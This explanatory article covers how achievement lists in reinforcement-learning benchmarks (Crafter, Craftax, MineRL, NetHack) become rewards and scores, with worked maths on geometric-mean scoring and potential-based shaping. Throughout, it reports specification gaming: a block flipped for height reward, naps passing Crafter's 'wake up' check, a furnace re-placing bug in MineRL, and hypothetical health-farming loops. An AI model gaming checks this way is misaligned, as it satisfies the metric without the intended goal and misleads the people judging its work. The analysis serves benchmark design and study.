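# Achievement-based success criteria in reinforcement-learning benchmarks and how they are gamed or mis-specified

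## What an achievement-based success criterion is

Reinforcement learning trains software, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, a program returns a number (the reward) that rates the result, and training makes the actions that led to high rewards more likely. Researchers compare methods on benchmarks, which are standard tasks with standard scoring, and many of these are video games. Under an achievement-based success criterion, an agent does well if it completes most of a list of events in the game, such as "collect a diamond" or "defeat a zombie". The benchmark's designers choose the events and write code that detects each one. Each event is called an achievement (or, in some papers, a milestone) and usually earns a reward only the first time it happens in a playthrough.

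### A short run of Crafter

*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (Hafner, 2021) introduced Crafter, a survival game on a flat map with 22 achievements. The agent is the program that learns to play, and the environment is the game, which responds to the agent's actions. At each step, the agent receives a small picture of the ground around its character and the items it carries, then picks one of 17 actions. Training adjusts the agent's policy, which is the rule it uses to pick actions. The policy is usually a neural network that turns pictures into probabilities of actions.

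Suppose the character starts on grass with some trees nearby. The agent walks to a tree and uses the "do" action, which puts one piece of wood in the inventory. The counter for "collect wood" goes from zero to one, and the agent receives a reward of +1. It gets nothing for gathering two more pieces, because that achievement has already been rewarded, but it needs them for building. In the game's code, which Hafner (2021) released with the paper, a table uses two pieces of wood, and a wood pickaxe uses one more and requires a table within one cell. The agent places a table (+1) and makes the pickaxe on the next step (+1). With a fourth piece of wood, it could have made a sword one step later. *CrafterDojo* (Park, Cho and Ahn, 2025) mentions the same three-step sequence of table, pickaxe and sword as an example of how quickly one task follows another in Crafter.

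Then a zombie kills the character, which ends the episode. An episode is one playthrough, starting in a fresh world, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Here the agent gained three points for achievements and lost 0.9, because Crafter subtracts 0.1 for each of the nine health points lost, so the return is 2.1. The next episode starts in a new random world, so the agent can't just repeat the same moves.

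### Goal, reward, check and reported number

"Success" in a run like this can mean four things. The intended goal is what the designers want the agent to do, whether or not the code captures it. The reward is the number the agent is trained to increase. The success check is the code that determines whether an achievement counts as done. The reported result is the number that researchers publish in a paper.

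Crafter's "wake up" achievement pulls all four apart. Hafner describes it as waking up safely after sleeping, and the game makes sleep dangerous: a zombie takes seven of nine health points from a sleeping character and only two from one that is awake. The intended goal, then, is roughly to find or dig a shelter and sleep there. The check is much looser. It requires that the character is asleep and that its energy is full. Energy starts full and drops by one after about thirty steps. From then on the sleep action works, and about a dozen steps of sleep fill the energy up again. A nap in an open field in broad daylight passes. (The code does withhold credit when an injury wakes the character, so it captures "safely" to the extent that nothing attacked during those dozen steps.)

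The reward differs from the check. The counter goes up every time the character wakes, but only the first waking in an episode adds to the reward, so an agent that wakes five times passes the check five times and gets one point. The reward also includes gains and losses of health, which are not tied to any single achievement.

Hafner computes a success rate for each of the 22 achievements, which is the share of training episodes in which the agent unlocked it at least once, and combines the rates into a single Crafter score. The instructions on PyPI's *Crafter* page, from which researchers install the game, are to report the success rates and the score instead of the reward. Researchers therefore train agents on the reward but compare them by the score, which Hafner lists as a caveat.

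An agent that picks its actions at random has a 93.6% success rate for waking up, compared with 73% for human experts. This is probably because the random agent tries to sleep about once every seventeen steps and the check requires only a nap, rather than because it protects itself better while sleeping.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends that researchers log measures of the real task separately from the training reward, because the policy optimizes the implemented reward rather than the intent behind it.

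### The three games

**Crafter** adapts ideas from Minecraft to a map of 64 by 64 cells with forests, lakes and caves. The character has to eat, drink and sleep while gathering materials and fighting off monsters. Some achievements stand alone, while others form a chain that ends in a diamond and is up to eight levels deep, according to *Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe. Making that pickaxe requires a table, a furnace, wood, coal and iron, and mining the iron requires a stone pickaxe. After several hours of practice, Hafner's human experts found a diamond in 12 of 100 games. In *Craftax* (2024), Matthews, Beukman and colleagues rewrote Crafter as Craftax-Classic, which runs about 250 times faster, and built a larger game, Craftax, with nine floors and 65 achievements. One member of the team,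 who knew the rules thoroughly, needed about five hours of play before first completing every Craftax achievement in a single run.

**Minecraft** is the commercial 3D game behind both. Park and colleagues call it the dominant testbed for agents that act in a simulated world, but complain that it is slow and prone to crashes. Matthews and colleagues got at most 133 steps per second out of MineRL, a research version of Minecraft, against 1,580 for Crafter and about 405,000 for Craftax-Classic. According to Hafner, there is also no settled way to measure how well an agent does in Minecraft. The game has achievements for human players, but an achievement's description can differ from what the game checks. According to the Minecraft Wiki, the description of "Getting Wood" tells the player to punch a tree until a block of wood pops out. The game only requires the player to pick up a log from the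 ground, so a log that somebody else cut should also count.

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game drawn in text characters. To win, the player must descend through more than 50 levels, retrieve the Amulet of Yendor, escape with it through five very hard final levels and offer it to a god. Players call this "ascension". *The NetHack Learning Environment* (Küttler, Nardelli et al., 2020) turned the game into a benchmark and defined solving it as ten ascensions in a row, in unseen dungeons and with randomly chosen characters.

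That definition is clear, but it was useless for training. *Syllabus* (2024) notes that a win can take a human player more than 50,000 steps, and *BALROG* (2024) puts the number in the hundreds of thousands. An agent that starts from nothing will practically never win, so it gets no reward to learn from. Küttler and colleagues judged ascension out of reach for the foreseeable future and recommended comparing agents on the in-game score in the meantime. Such a score is a proxy reward, a quantity that is easy to compute and stands in for the intended goal. They acknowledged its weakness, which is that expert players can win NetHack while keeping their score as low as possible. Six years later, the main NetHack agents in *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still train on changes in the score, but the paper's main measure of progress comes from *BALROG* and is based on how likely human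 players at the same stage are to go on to win.

### Why designers moved to lists

Older benchmarks, such as those built on Atari games, typically used the game's own score as the measure. Hafner prefers achievements because they range from easy to hard, which gives continuous feedback while a method is still weak, and because they show which abilities an agent has.

The first reason is easy to see in his results. He trained three leading methods of the time, DreamerV2, PPO and Rainbow, for a million steps each, and none of them ever collected a diamond. Had the diamond been the only criterion, all three would have scored zero, and none would have received a single reward to learn from. The list separates them. DreamerV2 collected coal in 14.7% of its episodes, PPO in 0.4% and Rainbow in none to speak of. (Methods have since moved on. With a thousand times as many steps, an agent that Matthews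 and colleagues trained in 2024 collected diamonds somewhat reliably.)

A single return doesn't show which abilities an agent has. The run above had a return of 2.1, which is also the average for Hafner's random agent. The agent in that run had worked out a short crafting chain, whereas the random agent mostly slept, collected saplings and planted them. The 22 separate success rates show this difference. NetHack's score has the same problem on a larger scale, since it adds up the depth reached, monsters killed, gold collected and things learned about magic items.

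However, each entry on the list needs its own check and reward, so the designers must get 22 or 65 small specifications right instead of one. The list is also a proxy. Hafner built Crafter to measure exploration, long-term reasoning and the ability to cope with unfamiliar worlds, and an agent could in principle work through the list without much of any of these abilities.

### Specification gaming and welcome surprises

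Specification gaming occurs when an agent satisfies the written objective without achieving the intended goal. This definition comes from the DeepMind article *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). In one of its examples, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent earned reward by flipping the block over.

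Many people also call specification gaming "reward hacking", but usage is not quite settled. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses "reward hacking" only for exploits a model learns during training, and studies specification gaming in language models already in use.

An unexpected solution can be a good one. In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol, and its move 37 in the second game went against a rule every student learns. In an interview reprinted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, recalls that Go players suspected the operator had made a mistake. The move helped AlphaGo win the game, and professionals now study ideas of this kind.

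Krakovna and colleagues place the flipped block and Move 37 at opposite ends of a spectrum. Both came from a search for whatever earns reward, but they differ in how correct the specification was. The goal in Go is to win, and the rules determine exactly who has won, so any legal way to win is a good one. The block task rewarded the height of the block's bottom face, which is only a proxy for stacking. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that there is no objective way to draw a line between the two ends.

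That concession matters for game benchmarks, where the intended goal is often stated only in a phrase in a paper. Some cases are still easy to judge. When Hafner trained DreamerV2 for longer, it built bridges across lakes, blocked arrows with stones and dug caves to hide in at night. No achievement requires a bridge or a cave, but the game is about surviving, and Hafner reports these behaviours with evident pleasure. Napping in an open field to collect "wake up" is closer to behaviour the designer did not intend. The natural test is whether the designer, watching the episode, would agree that the agent had done what the achievement was meant to reward, but the benchmark's code cannot run that test.

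Whether an exploit is a problem also depends on what the designer wanted the benchmark for. Krakovna and colleagues note that an exploit is a good sign if the aim is only to find out how well an algorithm maximizes a given reward, but a problem if the aim is to get the intended task done, such as stacking blocks. They also warn that a better algorithm may find an intricate exploit that a weaker one would have missed, so a specification error in a long-lived benchmark can remain harmless for years before an algorithm exploits it.

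### Where a criterion can fail

Krakovna and colleagues use "task specification" to cover the main reward, any auxiliary rewards, and the training environment. Specification errors in a list of achievements occur in three places.

The check can record a false success, crediting the agent with an achievement it did not complete in the sense the designers meant, as with the nap.

A benchmark can weight achievements wrongly even if it detects each one correctly. Crafter gives one point for a diamond, the same as for a sapling. Hafner notes that an agent with limited capacity may do best by mastering the easy tasks and ignoring the hard ones. If a game rewards a minor event every time it happens, repeating that event can earn more than reaching the goal.

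The episode can also end under the wrong condition. Crafter stops when the character dies, which is a termination, or after 10,000 steps, which is a truncation because a time limit ends the episode rather than an event in the game. Suppose a designer instead ended the episode as soon as the agent held a diamond, reasonably thinking that the hardest task was done. The agent would get one point for the diamond but lose the chance to get any more. An agent with a dozen other achievements within reach would then score higher by not collecting the diamond.

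## How benchmarks turn achievements into a reward and a score

Crafter, Craftax and the Minecraft diamond task all start from a list of achievements, but they differ a lot in how many points each achievement is worth and which score researchers should report. In Minecraft, an agent that collects every item on the list except the diamond gets 35% of the maximum under one set of rules and 92% under another.

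### Crafter's reward

In Crafter, an agent earns one point per achievement, loses 0.1 per health point lost and gets it back when the health point recovers. Over a whole episode the changes in health cancel, except for the difference between the first and last health values. The character starts with nine health points, which is also the maximum, so:

return = achievements unlocked − 0.1 × (9 − final health)

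Lost health lowers the return by at most 0.9, so Hafner points out that rounding the return up gives the number of achievements. A return of 2.1, for example, means three achievements and a dead character. Hafner added no separate penalty for death because losing health points already reduces the reward. A character with one health point left therefore loses only 0.1 by stepping into lava. An agent's main incentive to stay alive is that it could still unlock more achievements.

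Even a rule this simple can be implemented incorrectly. On the Craftax package page, Matthews and colleagues list two bugs that affected Craftax-Classic, their fast rewrite of Crafter, before version 1.6.0. Walking into lava killed the character without subtracting anything for its lost health, and a final blow could push health below zero, which subtracted too much. For example, if a zombie hits a sleeping character for seven points when it has two left, its health ends at −5 and the total deduction is 1.4. An episode with three achievements then returns 1.6, which rounds up to two instead of three. Matthews and colleagues call the bugs minor but say they may have changed how trained agents behave.

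### What a success rate covers

In Crafter, an agent may take one million steps in total, over as many episodes as it needs. Hafner kept this budget small because with a larger one, the benchmark would end up comparing computing resources instead of algorithms. According to Matthews and colleagues, the usual budget is 200 million steps for each Atari game and a billion for NetHack. They conclude that Crafter has in practice become mostly a test of how much an agent can learn from little experience.

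The success rates cover every training episode within the budget, including the earliest ones, before the agent has learned anything. An agent that learned halfway through training to unlock everything would still have success rates well below 100%. Each episode also counts equally, however long it lasts. Suppose an agent dies after 200 steps in each episode for its first 500,000 steps, then survives for 1,000 steps per episode for the next 500,000. It completes 2,500 early episodes and 500 late ones. If it unlocks an achievement in every late episode and in none of the early ones, the success rate for that achievement is 17%. A reader might well conclude from that figure that the trained agent usually fails.

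### The Crafter score

Hafner combines the 22 success rates into one number:

S = exp( (1/N) × Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1

Here N is 22 and sᵢ is the success rate of achievement i in per cent, from 0 to 100. The formula adds one to each success rate, takes the natural logarithms, averages them, exponentiates the average and subtracts one. Apart from the added one, this is a geometric mean, the 22nd root of the product of the 22 success rates. In a pure geometric mean, a single achievement at 0% would make the score zero. The added one prevents this, and the score still runs from 0 (nothing ever unlocked) to 100 (everything unlocked in every episode).

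Because of the logarithm, the sum depends on proportional changes in 1 + sᵢ. If an agent goes from never finding a diamond to finding one in 1% of its episodes, the sum grows by ln 2 − ln 1 = 0.69. If it goes from collecting wood in 90% of episodes to 95%, the sum grows by ln 96 − ln 91, or about 0.05. The first improvement counts about thirteen times as much as the second, and the same as raising another success rate from 49% to 99%. A success rate of 10% adds more than half of the most that an achievement can add to the sum.

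An agent that unlocks 20 achievements in every episode and never unlocks the other two earns 20 of 22 points for achievements, or 91%. Its score is exp((20/22) × ln 101) − 1, or about 65. If it also unlocks each of the other two in 1% of its episodes, its average return rises by 0.02 and its score rises to about 70.

The gap can be much wider than that. An agent that always unlocks the same 11 achievements and never the other 11 averages 11 per episode, as does an agent that unlocks each of the 22 in half of its episodes. Leaving health aside, they earn the same average reward, but the first scores 9 and the second 50. An agent that always unlocks the same achievements and never the rest would need 19 of the 22 to score above 50.

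Hafner wanted this effect. The score favours agents that explore widely over agents that perfect a few routines, and it accounts for difficulty without anyone having to rank the achievements beforehand. He also had in mind a second track in which agents receive no reward from the game and explore out of built-in curiosity. Such an agent may do something a few times, lose interest and move on, so a score that gives most of its credit for the first few successes suits it better than one that requires repetition.

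The drawback is that agents trained on the reward can rank differently by score than by return. In Hafner's own results, PPO has a higher score than Rainbow (4.6 against 4.3) but a lower return (4.2 against 5.0), although the returns vary so much between runs that this comparison is weak evidence.

The score also depends on the added one, which a comment in Hafner's scoring code describes as an offset of 1%. The smaller the offset, the more an achievement that never happens lowers the score. For the agent with 20 certain achievements and two missing ones, an offset of 0.1% would give a score of 53 instead of 65, and an offset of 10% would give 78. Nothing about the game makes one of these offsets right. Scores that use the same offset are still comparable with each other, but a score of 65% lacks the direct meaning of a count like 20 out of 22.

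### Craftax: four classes of achievement

Matthews and colleagues kept most of Crafter's reward for the larger game, Craftax, including the 0.1 per health point. At first they also kept one point per achievement. In early experiments, the agent usually died soon after entering the dungeons, and it learned to avoid them because staying on the surface could earn more reward. Suppose an agent expects to unlock two more easy achievements on the surface, but expects to die shortly after entering the dungeon. It would then earn two points by staying and only one by entering.

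They therefore sorted the achievements into four classes with different rewards. Entering the dungeon is now worth three points, so in the same situation going down yields more reward than staying.

| Class | Points each | Achievements | Total points | Share of maximum | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 1 | 25 | 25 | 11% | collect wood, collect a diamond |
| Intermediate | 3 | 18 | 54 | 24% | enter the dungeon, eat a snail |
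| Advanced | 5 | 15 | 75 | 33% | enter the sewers, cast a fireball |
| Very advanced | 8 | 9 | 72 | 32% | enter the graveyard, defeat the necromancer |
| All | | 67 | 226 | 100% | |

The Craftax paper and website both say there are 65 achievements. However, the list at the end of the paper has 67 entries, and reaching the maximum of 226 points that Matthews and colleagues use requires all 67.

Craftax puts all 22 of Crafter's original achievements in its basic class. An agent that unlocked all of them would earn less than 10% of the points in Craftax. Eating a snail is worth three points and a diamond is worth one, which makes some sense because snails live in the dungeons, where the agent has to survive to find one.

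Some of the other weights are harder to defend. An agent earns a total of 45 points, a fifth of the maximum, for reaching the eight lower floors, regardless of what it does there. Damaging the necromancer, the final boss, earns eight points. Defeating it earns another eight, or 3.5% of the maximum, the same as entering the realm of ice.

Researchers report the average reward as a percentage of 226, after either a million or a billion steps. Unlike Crafter's score, this one doesn't use a geometric mean, so it reports the same reward the agent trained on. The drawback is that the percentage of points can differ from the percentage of achievements unlocked. The best result on the project's scoreboard for a billion steps is 19.5%, or about 44 points. An agent could earn that by unlocking all 25 basic achievements and about six intermediate ones, nearly half of the list.

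The choice between a sum and a geometric mean affects how serious a bug is. Before version 1.5.0, an error made it hard or impossible for the first sapling a player planted to ripen, which made the achievement for eating a plant harder to get. Matthews and colleagues expect little effect on results because agents hardly ever eat a plant. That is right for a sum of points, but the Crafter score, a geometric mean, is most sensitive to changes in success rates near zero. An agent that dropped from 1% to 0% on this achievement would lose about 3% of its score.

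### The Minecraft diamond task

The only goal in the Minecraft task is to obtain a diamond. Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019) considered it practically impossible for an agent to find one by acting at random, so they added smaller rewards for eleven items that a player needs on the way (*The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*). An episode ends when the agent dies, when it obtains a diamond, or after 18,000 steps (15 minutes of play).

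Four years later, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) used the same twelve items for DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of the game and practises inside it. Each item was worth one point. The table shows the share of the maximum an agent has earned once it holds a given item and everything listed above it.

| Item | Competition reward | Running total | Share of maximum, competition | Share of maximum, DreamerV3 |
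|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 | 0.1% | 8% |
| Planks | 2 | 3 | 0.2% | 17% |
| Stick | 4 | 7 | 0.4% | 25% |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 | 0.7% | 33% |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Stone | 16 | 35 | 2.2% | 50% |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 | 4.3% | 58% |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 | 6.3% | 67% |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 | 10% | 75% |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 | 19% | 83% |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 | 35% | 92% |
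| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 | 100% | 100% |

An agent that makes an iron pickaxe every time but never finds a diamond gets 547 of 1,571 points under the competition's rewards, or 35%. With one point per item, it gets 11 of 12, or 92%. The relative difference is even larger early on. An agent that has just mined its first stone has 50% of the points with one point per item, but only about 2% under the competition's rewards.

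In *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Milani, Topin and colleagues (2020) describe a rule under which each step earns twice as much as the one before, and the diamond four times as much. The actual rewards break this rule twice, because the crafting table earns the same as the stick and the stone pickaxe the same as the furnace. Strict doubling would make every item worth more than all the earlier ones together, but with these two ties, an iron pickaxe (256) is worth slightly less than everything before it (291). The diamond is still worth almost twice as much as all the other items combined.

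The organizers deliberately chose steep rewards. In *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*, Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) write that these rewards favour agents that come closer to a diamond over agents that reliably collect the early items, and that they wanted the system to prevent specification gaming. Suppose one agent mines stone in every episode but gets no further, while another makes an iron pickaxe in one episode out of ten and achieves nothing in the rest. The second agent averages 54.7 to the first's 35 on the competition's rewards, but only 1.1 to the first's 6 on flat rewards. If the aim is to find the agent closest to a diamond, the steep rewards are probably the better choice here.

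They also make the score of a single episode easy to interpret. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues, 2021), the best single-episode scores of three agents were 35, 99 and 547. Each is a running total from the table, so the agents got as far as stone, the stone pickaxe and the iron pickaxe, respectively.

The competition ranked teams by their average scores, and very different agents can have the same average. An agent that always stops at the iron pickaxe would average about 547, and so would one that finds a diamond in 35% of its episodes and scores nothing in the others. The winning entry in the 2021 track that allowed any technique averaged 645.55, or 41% of the maximum, and found 21 diamonds in 100 episodes. The rewards for the diamonds themselves made up a third of its score.

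Hafner and colleagues use flat rewards because they make the return easy to interpret. DreamerV3's return of 9.1 means that it collected about nine items in an average episode. They also added 0.01 for each heart of health regained, subtracted 0.01 for each heart lost, doubled the time limit and changed how episodes end. But the flat return barely reflects whether the agent reaches the task's goal of finding a diamond. By the end of training, DreamerV3 found a diamond in 0.4% of its episodes, which contributed 0.004 to the 9.1. Hafner and colleagues therefore report separately how often the agent obtains each item.

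The choice of final item also affects how close an agent's score is to the maximum. In a later MineRL task, the goal is a diamond shovel, which adds 2,048 points to the existing rewards and raises the maximum to 3,619. The agent that always stops at an iron pickaxe still earns 547 points, but this is now 15% of the maximum instead of 35%.

### Paying for an item once

These totals count the reward for each item only once. MineRL also offers a "Dense" version of the task, which *Forgetful Experience Replay in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations* (Skrynnik, Staroverov and colleagues, 2020) describes as rewarding every item the agent obtains instead of only the first of its kind. Kanervisto, Scheller and colleagues trained their agent with a rule between these two, rewarding each item it needed until it had enough of them. This makes sense for logs, because a player needs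 several and the standard rule rewards only the first.

The standard once-only rule did not always hold in practice. On the forum of AIcrowd, which hosted the competition, a user posted *Repeated reward for logs and furnace*. The user reported that MineRL 0.2.4 gave the reward every time the agent's number of logs or furnaces went from zero to one. The agent could put down a furnace, break it, pick it up again and collect another 32 points. Doing this 32 times would earn as much as a diamond. The post does not mention any agent that exploited the bug, but the example shows how much a steep reward scale depends on the once-only rule, since a bug that repeated the reward for logs alone would have been nearly harmless.

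The once-only rule also complicates learning, because whether the next log earns a reward depends on what happened earlier in the episode. The current picture may not show that, since the agent could have used up its first log long ago. Hafner and colleagues dealt with this by showing DreamerV3 the largest number of each item it had held so far in the episode. Crafter's agents see only the picture, which includes the inventory but does not show whether the character has already eaten a cow.

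### How much one achievement is worth against another

Multiplying every reward by ten would leave the best way to play unchanged, so what expresses the designers' judgement is the ratio between rewards. In the competition, a diamond is worth 1,024 logs. For DreamerV3 it is worth one log. In Craftax, no achievement is worth more than eight times another. (Whether such ratios change the best policy is a separate question. They matter less when the items form a single chain, as in Minecraft, than when the agent can choose between branches, as in Craftax.)

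Flat rewards treat every achievement on a list as an equally valuable ability. This suits Crafter fairly well, since Hafner wanted to test a broad range of abilities. Its flat reward also favors beginners slightly less than it appears to, because a diamond requires nine other achievements first. Any episode with a diamond therefore earns at least ten points before the deduction for health. The same assumption is odd in Minecraft, because the task was not meant to test whether an agent can make sticks.

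The competition's rewards fit that task better, but they make the result depend on rare events. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues evaluated each entry over 100 episodes, so one diamond would have added 10.24 points to a team's average. The fourth-placed team in the 2021 research track, which had stricter rules, scored 10.33 in total.

Craftax relies on its designers to group achievements by difficulty. They know the game well, and their groupings are probably about right for a human player. But different achievements may be hard for a learning agent, and fixed weights cannot adjust to that.

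The Crafter score does adjust, because it weights each achievement by how often the agent already unlocks it. A small gain on an achievement that the agent never unlocks counts 91 times as much as the same gain on one that it unlocks in 90% of its episodes. This assumes that the achievements an agent rarely unlocks are difficult for it. They often are, but an agent may also skip an easy achievement because one point is not worth the detour. If it then starts unlocking that achievement in 1% of its episodes, its score rises by as much as if it had learned to find diamonds equally often.

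## What theory says about achievement rewards

Changing the weights on a list of achievements changes which agent scores higher. It may also change which policy is best, and there are mathematical results on when a change to the reward does that. For achievement rewards, the answer depends on whether the agent is ideal or still learning.

### Rewards that depend on the past

Most of the theory assumes that the game is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent picks an action, and the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and that action. A reward is Markov if it depends only on the current state, the action and the next state.

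A reward given only for the first unlock breaks this rule. In Crafter, eating a cow earns a point only the first time, but the map, the inventory and the character's health can be identical the second time, so the reward can't be computed from them alone.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, studied which tasks a Markov reward can express. They defined a task as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), and proved that under each definition, some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. In one example, there are two states with the same two actions in each, and the task is to use each action in exactly one state. Two policies do this. Any reward that makes both policies optimal makes both actions optimal in both states, so using the same action in both states is optimal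 too. An achievement list creates a similar difficulty, because what the agent should do next depends on what it has already done.

Some of the inexpressible tasks hardly matter in practice. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) re-examines one that requires the reward to rank two policies that differ only in a state neither ever reaches. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) points out that Abel and colleagues give counterexamples rather than a general rule for which tasks are expressible. Abel and colleagues do provide an algorithm that determines whether any given task in a finite environment is expressible. When they ran it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, they nearly always found some that no Markov reward could express.

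Adding the list of unlocked achievements to the state makes the reward Markov again. In Crafter, this list has 22 yes-or-no entries, so the state "next to a cow, no cow eaten yet" differs from "next to a cow, cow already eaten". The list multiplies the number of states by at most 2²², or about 4.2 million, although many combinations are impossible because some achievements require others.

A reward machine is a systematic way to write down such conditions. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) defines it as a small diagram of memory states, with rules for moving between them when certain events occur in the game. In the paper's main example, a robot must bring coffee to an office without breaking any decorations. The machine starts in a state where reaching the office earns nothing. Picking up coffee moves it to a second state, in which reaching the office earns one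 point and ends the task. Stepping on a decoration ends the task with no reward. The reward is Markov in the robot's position and the machine's state together, but not in the position alone.

A single achievement needs a machine with two states, "locked" and "unlocked", and a reward for moving from the first to the second. A list of 22 achievements needs 22 of these machines running in parallel. Because their memory is finite, the machines can express "collect ten logs" but not a reward that depends on an unlimited count of visits to a place.

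A reward machine also relies on separate code to report events, and that code acts as the success check. If it reports a nap in an open field as waking up safely, the machine rewards the nap.

A Markov reward can still depend on information the agent cannot see. Matthews and colleagues do not show Craftax agents which achievements they have unlocked, so an agent without memory cannot reliably follow a plan such as finishing the achievements on one level before going down to the next.

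### The shaping theorem

A shaping reward is an extra reward for intermediate steps, which designers add to make a distant goal learnable. A badly chosen one can teach the agent the wrong behaviour. In a 1998 experiment quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

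Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping reward that avoids this. The designer assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state s. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives the extra reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. With γ = 1 there is no discounting. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F to the original reward leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever potential the designer picks. They also proved that a shaping reward of any other form can make a worse policy optimal in some environment, so a designer needs to know more about the environment to use one safely. If the bicycle's potential rises as it gets closer to the goal and there is no discounting, riding away loses exactly as much reward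 as riding back gains, and a full circle adds no reward.

The reason is easiest to see by adding up the shaping rewards over an episode. Without discounting, the sum over an episode that visits states s₀, s₁, …, s_N is

(Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + (Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … + (Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)) = Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so all of them cancel. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives the version with discounting:

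shaped return = original return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The last term is harmless because the agent's actions cannot affect the state it starts in. Its actions do affect the state where the episode ends, so Grześ requires the potential to be zero in any such state.

He shows what happens otherwise with an agent that can choose between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The second is better under the original reward. With shaping, however, the first is worth 1000γ and the second 100 + 10γ, so the agent should choose the first whenever γ is above about 0.1.

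The condition also applies when a time limit ends the episode, which is easy to overlook. Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, trained a simulated cleaning robot with a potential based on its distance to the next target. Osei cites the theorem as a guarantee for any potential, but every episode stops after 40 steps, wherever the robot is. If the learning algorithm treats step 40 as the end, the potential there should be zero. The harmful effect is probably small here, since each cell of remaining distance subtracts 0.2 points at that step, while removing a piece of dirt earns one point.

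### The achievement list as a potential

Let Φ(s) be the total weight of the achievements unlocked so far. With no discounting, Φ(s′) − Φ(s) is the weight of the new achievement on a step that unlocks one and zero on every other step, which is exactly the achievement reward. The theorem therefore seems to apply, which would mean that a designer could add any list of achievements to a game without changing the best way to play.

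The guarantee that potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy doesn't apply to achievement rewards, because the potential is not zero at the end of the episode. The potential Φ is the total weight of the achievements unlocked so far, and the agent keeps those points when the episode stops. Since the potential starts at zero, the achievement rewards sum to its final value, Φ(s_N), which differs from policy to policy.

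Suppose the real goal has a reward of its own, such as 1,024 points for a diamond, and the designer adds a list of smaller achievements as a guide. Policy A is better at the goal than policy B. With the list added, B still comes out ahead if

(B's average points from the list) − (A's average points from the list) > (A's average goal reward) − (B's average goal reward)

Two invented agents, scored with the competition's rewards for the Minecraft diamond task, illustrate this. Agent A takes a dangerous route, finding a diamond in 10% of episodes and dying in the rest before it collects anything. Agent B makes an iron pickaxe in every episode but never finds a diamond. If only the diamond counted, A would average 102.4 points and B would average 0. Counting the other eleven items, worth 547 points in total, adds 54.7 to A's average and 547 to B's. B then wins by 547 to 157.1 without ever achieving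 the goal.

To satisfy Grześ's condition, the game would have to take back all the points for the smaller achievements when the episode ends. A would lose 54.7 points and B 547, which would put A ahead again. The agent would still receive a signal each time it made progress, which is the purpose of shaping. None of the benchmarks described so far takes the points back. Doing so in Crafter would make no sense, because the achievements are the coded objective and there is no separate goal reward. Every policy would have a return of zero, apart from changes in health. The theorem does not guarantee that the agent with the most points is the one Hafner would consider the most capable.

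Rewards for subgoals are safe in some games. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, which Klassen describes, an agent on a grid has to pick up four flags in order and then reach a goal square. The potential depends on how many flags it has collected. If t is the estimated number of steps to reach the goal directly, the potential starts at −0.9t, rises by 0.2t with each flag and is zero at the goal. An episode can end only at the goal with all four flags collected, so every episode earns the same 0.9t in shaping rewards. Grześ likewise shows that, without discounting, any potential is harmless if it has the same value in every final state. But episodes in Crafter, Craftax and Minecraft end when the agent dies or reaches a time limit, with whatever it has unlocked by then.

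Discounting adds a second mismatch. The theorem then requires the added reward to be γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), which is negative on a step where the agent achieves nothing new, whereas an achievement reward is zero on that step. With γ = 0.99, which Matthews and colleagues used in some of their Craftax runs, an agent that had already earned 20 points would have to lose 0.2 points on every such step.

### Rewards that pay in one direction

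Because the sum telescopes, an agent cannot collect rewards of this kind without limit. For example, the potential in Crafter's health reward is 0.1 times the character's health, so gains and losses cancel over an episode.

If Crafter gave a reward of 0.1 for each health point regained but no penalty for losing one, the terms would no longer cancel. Suppose an agent could lose and regain a health point in 50 steps (an invented number). By repeatedly hurting itself and recovering, it could do this 200 times in a 10,000-step episode and earn 20 points, almost as much as for all 22 achievements. The bicycle's reward had the same fault, and a later section describes a StarCraft case that involved regenerating shields.

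Penalizing lost health without rewarding recovery would cause the opposite problem. An agent that got hurt and recovered 100 times during a long life would lose ten points. Dying early would lose it at most 0.9 points, so a short life could yield more total reward.

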